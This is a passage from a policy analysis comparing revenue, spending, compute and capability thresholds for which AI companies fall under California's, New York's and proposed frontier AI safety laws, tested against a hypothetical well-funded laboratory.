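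They take more seriously the objection that their test would miss dangerous developers. If models well behind the frontier become able to help with a biological weapon, a rule for the biggest spenders won't cover most of the companies developing such models. They answer that the leading developers will still pose distinctive risks and need rules of their own. For the other developers, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer", though they support heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

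A threshold of $1 billion a year in R&D spending could leave out a laboratory that trained a model with 10^26 operations on a total R&D budget of $600 million, the low end of the earlier estimate for a new developer. That threshold is probably too high if the purpose is to cover well-funded laboratories with few sales.

### Spending tests in New York and in Anthropic's proposal

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. The hypothetical laboratory would meet that definition with a single training run. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that replaced the spending test with SB 53's figure of $500 million in revenue. Under the amended definition,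 the laboratory would not be a large developer.

The change made it easier for companies to comply in both states, but it copied the gap in SB 53. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If California now replaced its revenue test and New York did not, a laboratory could count as large in California but not in New York. CDT's list of considerations includes federal and international thresholds but not those of other states.

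SB 53's first revenue figure came from Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, which suggested two possible cut-offs, about $100 million in annual revenue and about $1 billion a year in R&D or capital spending. Including capital spending helps with the problem of purchased chips. The Assembly's privacy committee adopted only the revenue figure. The hypothetical laboratory, with $900 million in R&D, would have been a borderline case under the spending cut-off.

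### Bauer-Kahan's $100 million test

California may now return to a test based on spending. On 7 December 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee's hearing on SB 53 in September 2025, introduced Assembly Bill 1 to strengthen the law. The summary on her website, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), describes large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI R&D "and have the resources to meet" the strongest requirements. Those requirements would include having state-assigned evaluators work inside the company. Some lighter duties would apply to every frontier developer.

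The summary doesn't mention the $500 million revenue test. The spending test might replace it, serve as a second way into the upper tier, or be required in addition to it. The last possibility is unlikely because it would remove companies from the tier, while Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would extend the state's AI rules to more companies. Under either of the other two versions, the hypothetical laboratory would be a large frontier developer, since its final training run alone cost nearly three times the spending threshold.

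A $100 million spending test would nearly eliminate the lower tier. A run of 10^26 operations usually costs about that much or more, not counting salaries, experiments and failed runs, so nearly every company would meet the test in the year it trained a frontier model from scratch. The lower tier would mostly contain companies that trained a frontier model in the past and have since cut their research, or that spread a cheap run over two calendar years.

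Much cheaper computing would change this, just as it would have narrowed SB 1047. A laboratory could then train a frontier model, spend $60 million on R&D that year and stay in the lower tier. But the exemption would still benefit only companies with small research budgets, so it would match its purpose better than one that also spares a laboratory with $3 billion.

### A ballot measure with six tests

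Other drafters have avoided relying on one number. In January 2026, Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, submitted the amended text of a proposed ballot measure on "frontier AI companies". The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) explained that it would create an independent state commission to regulate them. To qualify on scale, a company would have to meet at least two of these six tests:

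- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of its value or operations
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI R&D spending
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from products or services that use AI
- AI training with more than 10^26 operations, or a figure that the commission later sets
- more than 500 employees worldwide working on AI

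The hypothetical laboratory meets three of the six criteria, those for capital raised, R&D spending and compute. It would still meet two if it cut its R&D budget in half. A subsidiary of a rich company may have raised no outside capital, but it could qualify through its compute, spending or staff. A two-out-of-six rule is harder to avoid than a single threshold, because rearranging one set of accounts usually isn't enough. It also takes longer to apply, and a company near several of the limits might need both an accountant and a valuer to find out whether it qualifies.

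Capital raised deserves more attention from legislators. Companies tend to announce their funding rounds but often keep their revenue and research budgets private. A laboratory also knows how much it has raised before it starts training. Total capital raised never falls, though, so a company that spent all its money years ago would still meet a threshold based on it. If legislators added capital raised as a second way for frontier developers to qualify for the upper tier, the tier would include well-funded developers whose revenue is below the $500 million threshold.

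Oldham's measure has two more requirements for coverage. The company must have its main frontier AI research operation in California, or at least 100 people there doing frontier AI work. This requirement, which SB 53's definitions don't include, would exclude most foreign developers. The company must also develop or control a system above a capability threshold, which the commission would define and review at least once a year. Companies newly covered by a revised threshold would have 90 days to comply, a grace period that SB 53 lacks.

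The table applies each company-size test to the laboratory as of 1 January 2027.

| Law or proposal | Company-size test | Result for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | Over $500 million in revenue last year, with affiliates | Lower tier |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models | Large developer |
| RAISE Act as amended | Over $500 million in revenue | Not a large developer |
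| Anthropic's proposal | About $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in R&D or capital spending | Borderline |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | Over $1 billion in AI R&D last year, or planned for this year | Covered, because of its plan |
| Assembly Bill 1 | Over $100 million a year in frontier AI R&D | Upper tier, unless the revenue test also applies |
| Oldham's ballot measure | Two of six tests | Passes the scale test |

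### Counting all of a developer's compute

Another option is to count all the operations a developer uses for AI research in a year, whichever models they go into. At the earlier price, the laboratory's $700 million would buy about 5 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times what went into its final run. With a company-wide total, no one would have to decide which model a synthetic dataset or a failed run belongs to. If the total included affiliates, a parent company couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting a run between two subsidiaries. Inflation and exchange rates also wouldn't affect a count of operations.

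The total would have to exclude the computing power used to serve customers. Otherwise a company with a popular chatbot might exceed the limit through sales even if it trained only modest models, which would bring back the problems of a revenue test. Separating training from serving customers can be awkward, because a company may use the same chips to serve customers during the day and train models at night. Some work does both, such as training a model on its own conversations with users. The threshold would also need to rise as computing power became cheaper, or it would gradually cover small companies.

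### Testing what the models can do

A capability test, which the California Report favoured for preventing misuse, comes closest to measuring danger but fits CDT's instructions worst. Developers can't test a model before training it, so they couldn't know at the start whether the law would apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still disagree about how to measure the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, and that these properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess.

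They also point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has an incentive not to look for one. Requiring every developer above the compute threshold to run the same tests would weaken that incentive, but it would also impose one of the main upper-tier duties on the lower tier in order to decide who belongs in the upper tier.

The ballot measure shows how quickly such tests can stop being meaningful. Until the commission wrote its own definition, a system could meet the capability threshold by passing three of five kinds of professional examination (such as those for lawyers and doctors), by working on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help, or by using more than 10^26 operations in training. Passing the examinations is weak evidence of whether a system could help someone make a pathogen. Capable but cheap models would pass them too, so which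 models are covered would depend mostly on the scale tests.

The next table sets the four kinds of test against CDT's criteria. It omits stakeholder input, which can't be judged in advance.

| | Revenue | AI research spending | Total research compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hypothetical laboratory qualify? | No, at $500 million | Yes at $100 million; at $1 billion, only if plans count | Yes, if the limit is below 5 × 10^26 | Depends on test results |
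| Can a developer know before training? | Usually, from last year's accounts | Yes, if the law uses last year's spending or a budget | Yes, from its planned use of chips | No |
| Is it simple? | Fairly, apart from affiliates and sales through partners | Less so, because the law must define AI research and treat purchased chips | One sum, once research is separate from customer use | No, because tests need choosing and updating |
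| Can outsiders check? | Mostly only for listed companies | Roughly, from funding and chip deals | Roughly, for a company with its own data centres | Yes for released models, no for internal ones |
| Who has used or proposed it? | California, and New York as amended | New York at first, and Assembly Bill 1 | Ball and Ramakrishnan, as spending on compute | The ballot measure, alongside other tests |

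A revenue test is simple and gives early notice, which helps explain why legislators keep choosing it, but it puts the laboratory in the wrong tier. An either-or rule would fix this with little extra work. A frontier developer would enter the upper tier if it had more than $500 million in revenue or spent more than a set amount on AI research. Companies above the revenue threshold could stop there, and only the others would need to calculate their research spending.

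Outsiders can check little about a private laboratory with an unreleased model under any of the four tests, so changing the test won't solve this. Requiring each frontier developer to tell the state which tier it is in, and which figures it used to determine that, would help whichever test is used.

### Two November reports on scope

*Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, is one of two November 2026 reports on California's next steps. It counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early design decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Its summary treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. On that view, the upper tier should include the developers that have the most information to disclose, and a laboratory that spends $900 million on research and sells almost nothing may know a good deal that the public doesn't. Ball, who had argued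 for a spending test in 2025, was on the report's advisory group.

The California Government Operations Agency's report followed on 18 November. Newsom had ordered it in September. The agency consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), promises "baseline standards for all AI developers" and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

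The phrase "all AI developers" is very unlikely to be meant literally, since the same announcement refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models". A literal reading would remove both of SB 53's thresholds, so a student who trained a small model at home would have to meet state safety standards. Two narrower readings are more plausible.

The phrase may mean every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Developers in SB 53's lower tier would then have to meet safety standards as well as publish basic facts, and the $500 million threshold would matter much less. Newsom's September order lends this reading some support because it credits SB 53 with establishing "baseline requirements", and even the law's broadest requirements apply only to frontier developers.

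The other reading concerns who writes the standards. The announcement contrasts standards set by the state with those that companies set for themselves, as large frontier developers now do in their frameworks. "All" may mean only that every company covered by the law would follow the same rules. The recommendation, under this reading, leaves open which companies the law should cover, and the revenue test could stay the same.

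Legislators may settle the matter before CDT's advice has much effect. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, like Assembly Bill 1, depends on the definition of a large developer. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on the same day as Assembly Bill 1, with Attorney General Bonta among its sponsors, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

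Becker's bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power among research, risk mitigation and serving customers. It would also let the Office of Emergency Services limit the compute used to build more capable systems. The monthly reports would supply most of the figures needed for a test based on research compute, but only for companies already in the upper tier. If that tier still depended on $500 million in revenue, the hypothetical laboratory could devote nearly all its chips to building a stronger model without having to report it.
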